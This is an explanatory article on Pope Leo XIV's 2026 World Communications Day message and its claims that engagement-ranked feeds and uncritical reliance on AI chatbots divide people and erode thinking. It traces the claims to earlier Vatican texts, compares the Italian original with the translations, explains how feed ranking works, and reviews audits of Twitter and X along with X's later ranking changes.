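# Engagement algorithms, polarization and AI as an "omniscient friend" in Pope Leo XIV's 2026 message

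## What does the message say about feeds and AI?

On 24 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* that digital technology could change how people think, talk and form relationships. The text was his message for the 60th World Day of Social Communications, a yearly Catholic observance about the media. Much of it deals with artificial intelligence (AI) that imitates human voices, faces and friendship. In the section "Do not renounce your ability to think", Leo claims that social media and the habit of treating AI as an all-knowing friend divide people and dull their thinking. Researchers have studied some of these claims for more than a decade and others for only a few years.

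World Communications Day goes back to the Second Vatican Council, the meeting of the world's Catholic bishops in Rome from 1962 to 1965. In its decree on the media, *Inter Mirifica* (1963), the council asked every diocese to set aside a day each year to teach Catholics their responsibilities toward the press, film, radio and television. Pope Paul VI began the tradition in 1967 (Glatz, *World Communications Day 2025*, 2025), and early papal messages for the day covered subjects such as television, cinema and audio cassettes. Most dioceses observe the day on the Sunday before Pentecost, and in 2026 that Sunday was 17 May. Pope Leo's message came out months earlier, on the feast of Francis de Sales, the patron saint of journalists. It was his first for the occasion since becoming pope in May 2025, and Guzik, in *Pope Leo gives programmatic message on AI*, read it as a statement of what Leo intends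 to do about AI.

Leo opens with "Dear brothers and sisters", but he is writing for more than Catholics. Later he addresses the heads of online platforms, AI developers, national lawmakers, international regulators and media companies. In the part about thinking, he addresses no particular group and writes of "our" abilities. He doesn't distinguish between teenagers and adults, or between people who check a feed twice a day and people who use one constantly. A study of one group can therefore give only limited support to his claims about everyone.

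### The seven claims

A feed is the stream of posts that a social media platform shows a user. The simplest kind is chronological and shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Engagement-based ranking instead uses an algorithm to estimate how likely the user is to engage with each post, and puts the likeliest near the top. Engagement means anything the platform can measure a user doing with a post, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or lingering over it. What people click on can differ from what they say they want to see when asked, which researchers call their stated preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter by comparing its engagement ranking with a chronological feed and with users' stated preferences.

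Leo aims only at algorithms "designed to maximize engagement", so a chronological feed falls outside his criticism. In order, and close to his wording, he claims that:

1. These algorithms reward quick emotions and penalize the slower effort to understand and reflect.
2. They group people into bubbles of "easy consensus and easy outrage".
3. They reduce people's ability to listen and think critically.
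4. They increase social polarization.
5. A "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an omniscient "friend" and an "oracle" makes this worse.
6. Such reliance can erode the ability to think analytically and creatively.
7. AI's growing control over the production of texts, music and videos risks turning people into "passive consumers of unthought thoughts".

Much of Leo's argument about feeds depends on bubbles. He writes that the algorithms weaken listening and raise polarization by grouping people into bubbles, so he is explaining these effects as well as asserting them. A study could find that feeds increase polarization and still count against his explanation, if its users saw plenty of posts from the other side and got angry at them.

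Leo is less confident about AI than about feeds. He uses the plain present tense for the algorithms, which "reward", "penalize", "reduce" and "increase". Reliance on AI, by contrast, "can" erode thinking, and evading mental effort "threatens" to diminish people's skills "in the long run". The Vatican's Dicastery for Communication had been blunter a few months before. Its *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025) stated that overreliance on AI "weakens critical thinking and creative skills". Leo's version is easier to defend. It is also harder to refute, since almost no short experiment could rule out something that *can* happen over many years.

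People who consult AI as a friend or oracle are usually using a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). An LLM learns from vast amounts of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeatedly making that prediction and adding the result to the text. Developers also train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Leo calls the output "artificial statistical compilations", which describes the prediction but not the further training.

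Pope Leo XIV objects here to an attitude. He lists four roles that people hand to AI: friend, source of all knowledge, archive of every memory, and oracle. The words "naive and unquestioning" limit the complaint to people who accept what they get without checking it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft and then argues with it is not obviously a target. (A separate warning, about chatbots that are too "affectionate", comes in the next part of the message.)

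Leo says people could lose analytical and creative thinking, and also the ability to "distinguish between syntax and semantics", that is, between how words are arranged and what they mean. He fears that people will stop noticing when a fluent, grammatical sentence is false or means little. He then widens the list to "cognitive, emotional and communication skills", only some of which a reasoning test would cover.

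The claim about "unthought thoughts" is often taken out of context. Leo makes it in a paragraph about generated media, where he worries that AI will dismantle much of the human creative industry and leave people with anonymous products. Some summaries apply it to chatbot use instead. Guzik, for instance, merges two of Leo's sentences, so that avoiding the effort of thinking for oneself turns people into passive consumers. Guzik also says that avoiding this effort "erodes" people's capacities, whereas Leo wrote only that it risks doing so. The Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026) keeps the phrase in the context of texts, music and video. The difference affects what would count as evidence. An experiment on students who write essays with a chatbot is relevant to the claim about eroded thinking, but much less relevant to people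 who listen to generated songs.

Pope Leo XIV grants that AI can give "support and assistance" with communication tasks, and he recommends "the wise use of the powerful tools at our service". He writes that the task is "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it", through an alliance based on responsibility, cooperation and education.

### The Italian original and the translations

Leo's message has official versions in several languages, and the Vatican press office bulletin, *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026), marks the Italian as the original. Journalists made their own English versions in the first days after its release. The National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo* (2026) printed a full English text translated from the Polish. Most of the differences between the versions are harmless, but four concern the claims above.

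| Italian original | Literal sense | Official English | Early press versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chiudendo gruppi di persone in bolle* | closing groups of people in bubbles | "grouping people into bubbles" | "closing" (Catholic News Service); "locking" (National Catholic Register) |
| *facile indignazione* | easy indignation | "easy outrage" | "rage" in a paraphrase and "easy indignation" in a quotation (Catholic News Service); "easy indignation" (Guzik) |
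| *A questo si è aggiunto* | to this has been added | "This is further exacerbated by" | "Added to this is" (Catholic News Service); "On top of that, there is" (National Catholic Register) |
| *pensieri non pensati* | thoughts not thought | "unthought thoughts" | "ill-conceived ideas" (National Catholic Register) |

"Rage" is the version most likely to mislead. Indignation and outrage are anger at something a person judges to be wrong, while rage needs no moral judgment. A reader who starts from "rage" will picture people losing their tempers, but Leo is describing people who agree too easily about what is wicked.

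The difference in the third row matters more. In the official English, reliance on AI "exacerbates" what the feeds have done, and Leo's last point about the feeds is that they increase polarization. An English reader can fairly conclude that he blames chatbots for deepening political division. In the Italian, he says only that this reliance has come on top of the feeds. He then writes that all of it can "further" wear down people's ability to think, so both versions describe some worsening, but in the Italian it concerns thinking. The French follows the Italian on this point. The claim that AI makes polarization worse therefore rests mostly on the English translator's choice of verb. It is still worth testing, because the English text is official and many people will read only that version.

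The Italian wording on bubbles is the stronger of the two, because "closing" means that an algorithm shuts like-minded people in, while "grouping" could mean only that it sorts them together. The Italian and French headings also give almost different advice. The Italian means roughly "do not give up your own thinking", whereas the French means "do not give up your convictions".

### Evidence, and how to measure polarization

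Pope Leo XIV begins the part on thinking by saying that there "has long been abundant evidence" about engagement algorithms, but he cites none. The message's only footnote is to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, on the creation of humanity in God's image. A pastoral letter need not list experiments, but a claim of "abundant" evidence is worth checking. Read strictly, it applies only to the sentence it appears in, about quick emotions and reflection. The next sentence, on bubbles and polarization, does not mention evidence, though most readers will assume the claim applies there too. He does not appeal to evidence for the effects of AI on thinking.

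Leo does not define "social polarization", so checking his claim about it requires choosing a definition. Political scientists distinguish ideological polarization, a widening gap between people's positions on issues such as taxes or immigration, from affective polarization, a gap between how warmly people regard their own political side and the other. A voter with moderate views on every issue may still detest the opposing party. In the United States, social identity explains this hostility better than disagreement over issues does, according to a summary by University of Arizona researchers of work by Shanto Iyengar and colleagues. Warmth toward one's own party has stayed fairly steady while dislike of the other has grown. Affective polarization is the closer match for Leo's message, since he writes about outrage and a lost ability to listen, and never about policy positions.

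Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 to 100 degrees. Ratings above 50 mean warm feelings, and ratings below 50 mean cold ones. The polarization score is the rating for one's own party minus the rating for the other, so a person who gives them 80 and 25 scores 55. The *Election 2024 Report* gives typical averages from after the 2024 US presidential election, with Democrats rating fellow Democrats at 75.9 and Republicans rating Democrats at 30.3. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that affective polarization rose again in the 2024 round of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Leo was writing for the whole world, and these American figures about two parties do not automatically carry over to countries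 with more parties or only one.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that moved hostile political posts lower in some people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for a week. Those people then rated supporters of the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer, on a 100-degree scale, than a control group did. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers equated the shift to about three years of change in American opinion, which implies a long-term trend of about 0.7 degrees a year. The same result can therefore seem trivial when given in degrees and alarming when given in years. Participants rated only the other side, so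 the polarization score, which measures the gap between feelings about the two sides, changed by the same amount only if feelings about their own side did not change.

Other studies report effects in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely a result varies between people. Dividing an effect by the SD lets researchers compare outcomes on different scales, such as a thermometer rating and a score on a reasoning test. If ratings of the other party have an SD of 20 degrees, a shift of 2 degrees is 0.1 SD. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, if ratings follow a bell curve. A common rule of thumb, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, treats 0.2 SD as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but it doesn't account for how many people an effect reaches or how long it lasts. An effect of 0.1 SD might merit a papal message if it builds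 up year after year across a whole population, but hardly if it fades within a month, and a week-long experiment cannot show which will happen.

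## Where do these ideas come from, and how has Leo XIV developed them since?

Most of what Leo says about feeds appeared in Vatican texts before he became pope. His predecessor, Pope Francis, complained for years that life online divides people, though he did not always blame the same cause.

### Division online, from users to platforms

In *We are members one of another*, his message for World Communications Day, Pope Francis (2019) wrote that identity on social media too often depends on opposition to outsiders: "we define ourselves starting with what divides us". People then form groups that exclude anyone different, and some of those groups stir up "spirals of hatred". He also compared the internet to a web that can trap people in isolation, and worried about young "social hermits" who withdraw from society altogether.

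This comes close to Leo's claims about bubbles and polarization, but Francis never mentions algorithms in the 2019 message and instead blames the way people behave. On that account, a chronological feed could do as much harm as an engagement-based one, because users would still choose whom to follow and whom to despise. Leo attributes the sorting to the ranking itself. Changing the ranking should therefore make people less hostile to one another if Leo is right, but have little effect if the 2019 account is closer to the truth.

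Francis soon placed more of the blame on the platforms. In paragraph 45 of *Fratelli Tutti*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on fraternity and social friendship, Pope Francis (2020) wrote that many platforms bring like-minded people together and shield them from debate. He added that false news and hatred spread more easily in these closed circuits, and that large economic interests are behind them. He took the passage from *Christus Vivit*, his 2019 letter to young people. So Leo's claim about bubbles, including the profit motive, is nearly seven years older than his message, and his Italian text uses the same image of closure.

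By 2023 the Vatican had also adopted the technical vocabulary. The Dicastery for Communication's *Towards Full Presence* (2023), a reflection on how Christians should behave on social media, described users as "both consumers and commodities". It explained that personalized results confirm what people already believe and isolate them in "filter bubbles", or views of the world narrowed by an algorithm. Its advice was still mostly about personal behavior. It advised Christians to be choosier about what they take in, listen deliberately and treat strangers online as the Good Samaritan treated the injured man on the road. The Dicastery assumed that people would use social media and addressed only how they should use it.

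AI entered the argument in the message for 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*. In it, Pope Francis (2024) called social media "the first wave of artificial intelligence" and described generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, as a "qualitative leap" beyond it. This is a precedent for Leo's argument, which starts with feeds and then adds chatbots. It matches the Italian wording of Leo's message more closely than the English.

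In 2024, Francis feared that people would end up in "echo chambers", groups whose members mostly hear views they already share, and that society would split into camps. He also had a contrasting fear that sources of information would be "reduced to one alone", so that an algorithm would foster a single way of seeing things and everyone would get the same answer. Leo's "oracle" belongs with the second fear, since an oracle that everyone shares could make people agree too much.

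The two popes also differ on whether polarization is deliberate. Francis asked for rules against the misuse of AI "for the purpose of reducing pluralism, polarizing public opinion or creating forms of groupthink". He was thinking of instruments "in the wrong hands", used by people who want to polarize. In Pope Leo XIV's account, algorithms divide people in the ordinary course of business because engagement "is profitable for platforms", so the harm would continue even if regulators caught every propagandist. Francis had moved some way toward this view by his last message for the day, in January 2025, when he complained of a "programmed dispersion of attention" by systems that profile people for the market.

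### Thinking, and the machine that knows everything

The complaint that digital life makes people think less well also predates Leo. Catholic News Agency (2023) highlighted a line in *Towards Full Presence* about "the loss of our ability to think deeply and purposefully". The dicastery blamed digital culture in general, and was also concerned about information overload and constant scrolling. Leo's claim that engagement algorithms reduce critical thinking is narrower and easier to test, because researchers can experiment with a ranking in a way they can't with a whole culture.

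Pope Francis wrote in 2024 that wisdom "cannot be sought from machines". He argued that machines can store and correlate far more data than people can, but that only human beings can make sense of it. This already rules out treating AI as an oracle, but the argument is about what machines are and would hold even if using them harmed no one's mind. Leo adds a claim about harm to the people who rely on them. Unlike Francis's argument, this claim could be refuted by evidence of what happens to people over time.

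The closest source for that claim is *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education issued in January 2025. In its section on education, *Antiqua et Nova* warns that heavy use of AI could make students dependent on it and erode their ability to do some things on their own. It adds that many systems supply answers that a teacher would want students to find themselves. The note also connects AI with political polarization, but through misinformation, which AI can help to spread. Leo's concern is that a chatbot could deepen division by becoming the only adviser people trust. Evidence for one of these effects would not establish the other.

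When the Dicastery for Communication announced the 2026 theme in September 2025, it mentioned both technologies together, from "algorithms curating news feeds to AI authoring entire texts and conversations". Most of the material was therefore in place before Leo wrote his message.

Leo's clearest addition is his claim that algorithms maximize engagement, and that they reward quick emotions and penalize reflection. Francis made neither point in his 2019 or 2024 message. The all-knowing "friend" is also new. Francis had discussed machines that seem wise, but Leo worries that they also seem fond of us. Later in the January message, he describes chatbots surrounding people with "a world of mirrors", so that they no longer meet anyone different from themselves. This can happen even without a social media feed. The last of the seven claims, about AI-made culture and "unthought thoughts", has no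 real counterpart in either of Francis's messages.

Leo also writes with more certainty than Francis did. Francis wrote much of his 2024 message as questions, with eleven in a single paragraph. He asked, for example, how to make the criteria of search engines more transparent and how to preserve pluralism. Leo states several of these worries as fact. Francis was no more opposed to technology than Leo is, and he quoted the theologian Romano Guardini, who had urged readers a century earlier not to reject "the new" for the sake of a beautiful world that was going to disappear anyway.

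### How readers received it

Admirers have mostly praised the message's moral purpose. Prakash (2026), writing from Ahmedabad, India, a few days after World Communications Day, called it "incisive" about the challenges facing modern communications and saw its constant theme as the need for communications to be human. In January, Guzik read the message as a statement of what Leo intended to do about AI. Leo's encyclical on AI, published in May, further supported that reading.

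Neither writer's approval is much evidence that feeds polarize people. A reader can share Leo's view of human communication and still think he is wrong about the causes of polarization. Francis's 2019 message is a good starting point for such a reader.

### The address of 22 May

Leo returned to the message on 22 May, five days after the World Day, at an audience with people who had attended a conference on media and digital literacy in Rome the day before. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”*, told them that the Church "finds herself compelled" to help bring media, information and AI literacy into education systems. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check what they produce. Leo hoped that such teaching would help people learn to think critically.

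He warned of the damage done "when chatbots and other technologies exploit our need for human relationships", which he included among the signs of "an eclipse of the sense of what it means to be human". He kept the part of the January argument about the artificial friend but left out the part about the feed, and did not mention algorithms or polarization. One speech to specialists in literacy is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, particularly when a long encyclical was due three days later.

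The May address changed the purpose of literacy. In January Pope Leo XIV wanted people, including older adults and those on the margins of society, to learn how algorithms shape their perception, why certain content appears in their feeds and how the AI economy makes money. In May he talked mainly about children and the young, who should learn "moderation and discipline" from parents and educators, a phrase he took from the council's 1963 decree. He added that digital literacy must include "an education in the truth about God and about humanity", so a secular school could hardly teach all of what he proposed in May, as it could with his January proposals.

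### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed his encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it on 25 May. The Vatican press office noted in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) that the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that letter, which began the Church's modern social teaching, Pope Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution by writing about workers, employers and the state. By choosing its anniversary, Leo XIV treated AI as a question of economic power as well as personal conduct.

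Pope Leo XIV (2026) returns to the concern with thinking in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He warns in paragraph 100 that ready-made answers weaken creativity and judgment, which is the encyclical's closest parallel to the January message's claim about eroded thinking. Paragraphs 139 and 140 take up a slightly different worry, about the desire to ask questions. A student might keep every skill that a reasoning test can measure and still lose the habit of wondering about anything, and a test that supplies the questions would not detect the loss. Leo also concedes in paragraph 98 that statements about AI quickly become outdated. That warning applies to his own description of AI output as "statistical compilations" and to any experiment on a chatbot that its makers have since replaced.

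In paragraphs 132 to 137, Leo treats truth as a common good and calls for an "ecology of communication". In Catholic teaching, the common good is the set of social conditions that allow people to flourish, together and individually. Leo insists in paragraph 61 that it is more than the sum of individual gains. A feed could therefore please every user and still damage something they share. Leo also draws the comparison with ecology in paragraph 76, where he writes that people can preserve or exploit the "digital ecosystem", and share or monopolize it, much like the natural environment.

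Paragraph 170 deals with the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling it, and recommends digital sobriety, which is still advice about habits. The next paragraph turns to the "architecture of visibility" and the people who decide what everyone else sees. Leo had also mentioned this power in his January message, when he warned about "oligopolistic control of algorithmic systems" by a handful of companies. But that warning came well after the part on thinking, and he did not use it to explain why people were becoming divided or shallow.

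In paragraphs 68 to 72, Pope Leo XIV explains the new emphasis by applying the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families and local groups can do for themselves. Catholics have usually applied this principle to the state. Leo argues that the highest level in the digital world is "not the State" but the large technology companies, which set "conditions for access, rules of visibility, forms of interaction" and even economic opportunities. Subsidiarity then requires that they not impose these rules in an "opaque and unilateral manner". The safeguards he lists are independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways for users to seek redress. He goes further in paragraph 67, where he counts algorithms, platforms and data among the goods intended for everyone, so their owners have duties to people who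 do not own them.

This argument does not depend on what feeds do to their users, so an experiment that failed to show feeds cause polarization would not undermine it. If a platform began ranking posts by whether people on opposing sides valued them, and its users grew friendlier as a result, Leo's January complaint would lose most of its force. His complaint in paragraph 71 would still apply if the company had made the change in secret and answered to nobody for it.

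This argument also has a weakness, because people can close an account far more easily than they can leave a country. A critic could say that a company whose customers are free to leave is not an authority in the relevant sense. Leo's case rests on his statement that these companies "de facto" have power over everyday life and monopolize expertise, data and decisions. That is plausible for a business that depends on one platform to reach its customers, but less plausible for someone who uses four platforms to pass the time.

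Leo discusses polarization in paragraph 63 as a failure of politics. When politics "reduces itself to short-term calculations or sterile polarizations", he writes, talk of the common good loses credibility and divisions grow. He does not mention algorithms there, or polarization in paragraph 71, where he describes the power of platforms. He also does not want disagreement to vanish. In paragraph 62 he writes that people with real ideological differences can still reach a few basic agreements through dialogue, and he calls the building of a people "slow and arduous", quoting an earlier text. The "easy consensus" of the January message is presumably consensus reached without that work.

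## How can a feed reward quick emotion over reflection?

A feed can favor indignation without containing any rule about emotion. Engineers decide which reactions to count and how much weight to give each, users supply the reactions, and the resulting scores determine the order of the posts. Leo's first claim, that engagement algorithms reward quick emotions and penalize the effort to reflect, is therefore about both how people react to posts and how companies weight those reactions.

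### How engagement-based ranking works

Designers of early recommender systems asked people for ratings, such as Netflix's stars. Few people will rate every film they watch or post they read, so designers turned to behavior such as clicks and purchases, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*. X (2026) describes a current system in the overview of its ranking code, which it updated on 15 May 2026. In outline, X builds its "For You" feed in five steps:

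1. **Gather candidates.** The system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and adds posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
2. **Predict each reaction.** A transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, takes in the user's history and estimates the probability of 15 actions for each post. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering, but also blocking the author and reporting the post.
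3. **Compute a score.** The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results: score = sum of (weight × predicted probability). Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so they pull a post down.
4. **Sort.** After some adjustments, such as marking down repeated posts by one author, the highest scores go to the top.
5. **Learn from the result.** Whatever the user does next becomes part of the history behind later predictions.

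An example with invented numbers shows how much a feed's ranking depends on its weights. A like is worth 1 point, a reply 10 and a share 5. The feed ranks two posts, an indignant one about a politician and a careful explanation of the same dispute. The last two rows of the table add a survey question, explained below.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | Indignant post: probability | Indignant post: points | Careful explanation: probability | Careful explanation: points |
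|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Share | 5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Engagement score** | | | **0.60** | | **0.21** |
| Would answer "worth my time" | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| **Score with survey** | | | **0.80** | | **1.41** |

The indignant post scores almost three times as high as the explanation on engagement alone, although the explanation gets more likes. Two thirds of the indignant post's score comes from replies, and the formula counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one. Real weights have been more lopsided. In code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

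Negative weights can push such a post down. If the indignant post had a 1% chance of making the user block its author, and a block counted for −40, the post would lose 0.40 points and drop just below the explanation. Twitter's 2023 formula gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. But this only helps when readers object to a post, and people who enjoy being indignant rarely block the source of it.

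Now suppose the company also predicts whether the user would call each post "worth my time", and gives that answer a weight of 4. The post that ranked first now scores 0.80 and the other scores 1.41, so their order reverses. At a weight of 1, the scores would be 0.65 and 0.51, and the order would stay the same. The two posts tie at a weight of about 1.56. A company could therefore say truthfully that it ranks by what users value, even if the survey changed almost nothing.

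Companies already do something like this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a day-long workshop with 18 experts, most of them from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms were using surveys about individual posts. They question a small sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The predictions are rough, and one platform reported that they typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. Real predictions for two posts would usually be much closer together than the 0.05 and 0.30 in the table, so a survey term would change the order of the feed less.

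Even so, when Facebook included a predicted "worth your time" answer in its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. The next year it stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. In the invented example, only likes would then count, and the explanation would score higher, 0.06 to 0.05.

### Why a well-meaning company can misread its users

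Leo mentions that engagement is "profitable for platforms", and many critics blame only the profit motive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that the problem would remain even if a company cared only about its users' welfare. They compare such a company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

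In a mathematical model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it appears, and if the item appeals to it, the user automatically moves on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, but after that it decides whether to stay only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user actually wants.

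Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after food that people can't stop eating.

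A session then has two parts. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* from each item. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs the user *W* in lost time. Adding the parts gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

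Raising *p* increases the number of items a user views but reduces the user's net benefit. With the invented values *v* = 2, *W* = 1, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0, the user views 10 items on average and gets a net benefit of 10. If one company improves its content so that *q* rises to 0.95, its users view 20 items and gain 20. If another company keeps *q* at 0.9 and raises *p* to about 0.91, its users also view 20 items but gain nothing. Session length doubles at both companies, so neither can tell from it which kind of change it has made.

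If the second company raises *p* any further, a visit becomes a net loss and the reflective self stops opening the app. Engagement, which had been climbing steadily, drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this resembles what happens when heavy users suddenly announce they are deleting their accounts.

They do not conclude that everything impulsive is bad. In another of their examples, content becomes more moreish and more valuable at the same time, so the user's benefit can rise along with engagement at first and fall only after *p* passes a certain point. Engagement is then a good guide to the user's benefit over only part of the range, and the company needs some other kind of data to find out which part it is in.

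An economist might object to treating the reflective self as the real one. Someone who tells a survey that he wants long articles but watches comedy clips all evening may be reporting what he thinks he ought to want, which is why economists have traditionally trusted behavior over surveys. The model also does not include anger. A feed of puppies could be as moreish as a feed of political insults, so researchers have to study real feeds to find out whether engagement ranking favors indignation in particular.

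### Audits of Twitter and X

A 2021 meta-analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that each additional moral-emotional word made a Twitter message 12% more likely to be shared. Another study found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. Neither result isolates the algorithm's effect, because users may have chosen to follow angry accounts. Some attempts to replicate the findings on emotion also gave mixed results.

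Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from that of users' choices about whom to follow. From 11 to 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts in each person's engagement-based feed, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the two sets of posts shuffled together. For each post, they judged which emotions the author was expressing, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also judged whether the author was expressing hostility toward the other side.

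Posts from the engagement feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger, just short of a medium effect by Cohen's rule of thumb. Sadness and anxiety rose by about half as much. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The engagement feed also contained 0.24 SD more hostility toward the other political side. The researchers put the same questions about the posts to GPT-4, an LLM, and found differences in the same direction.

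Readers felt more of all four emotions after the engagement posts, including happiness, though anger rose the most. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, since companies test whether their rankings bring people back. Leo's phrase "quick emotions" fits this result well, since it covers pleasant feelings too.

Overall, participants wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. But for political posts, where the algorithm amplified anger most, they rated its choices 0.18 SD lower. Ranking the same posts by what participants said they wanted to see reduced the anger, although it seemed to do so partly by favoring views they agreed with.

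The audit has some limits. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to rate posts they might normally have scrolled past. It was also a snapshot, so it can't show whether the feelings it recorded last long enough to change anyone's attitudes. The audit probably understates the algorithm's harmful effects, because the algorithm had already influenced the chronological feed used for comparison. Over time, people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and people who post learn to write what it promotes.

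Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) found much the same thing in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*. They also used a browser extension and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic posts.

Epstein and colleagues studied a later version of the feed with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked people how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used an LLM to identify the values posts expressed. Posts from followed accounts tended to match people's values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Posts the algorithm amplified had a slightly negative correlation with those values, at −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

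Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the result. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but they matched people's values less closely, and Democrats had a weak tendency to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. If X gives replies a heavy weight, a user who argues with an infuriating post will get more infuriating posts to argue with. This is plausible, and it is the same pattern as in the invented example, this time with real users. But the engagement records cover only 961 reactions from 149 participants, and Epstein and colleagues write that an experiment still has to test the mechanism.

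In the study, likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement, went mainly to posts that matched people's values. The university's publicity for the study, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overgeneralizes when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

### What X has changed

Both audits describe rankings that X has since changed. In September 2025, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the aim was to get users away from "the political crusades" and into their own niches (Tubefilter, 2025). Elon Musk, X's owner, promised that by December people would be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok, the AI model built into X.

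In its May 2026 code overview, X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and now uses a Grok-based transformer to determine what is relevant from each user's history. But the final score is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions. A better predictor doesn't fix the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, and it could make it worse, because the company would get better at finding posts that a user can't resist.

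Outsiders can't fully reconstruct the result. The overview gives no values for the weights. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, puts a like at 0.5, but that number means little without the weight for a reply. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* pointed out that X had not released its training data or its final model, which matters more now that the model does most of the ranking. In May X added a small pre-trained model, which lets outsiders run the pipeline but doesn't show them exactly what the full-size system would choose.

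In June 2026 Bier was still showing prototypes of user controls. In one, a user typed a request and Grok set sliders for the share of posts about science, sports and other topics. But Bier wrote that it was "unclear that algo preferences can be expressed through toggles", according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). He may be right to doubt it, since most platforms at the 2023 workshop reported that only a few percent of their users adjusted any ranking control apart from following accounts.

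X then changed the ranking itself. In July it began showing people's posts more often to "mutuals", accounts that follow each other. Bier's reason, quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), was that replies from strangers had made the reply section feel like a "battleground". A month later, after the study by Epstein and colleagues appeared, he gave a fuller explanation, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the prediction of replies had been the "largest contributor" to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. X had known that angry replies brought people more ragebait, so it had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends. According to Bier, this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

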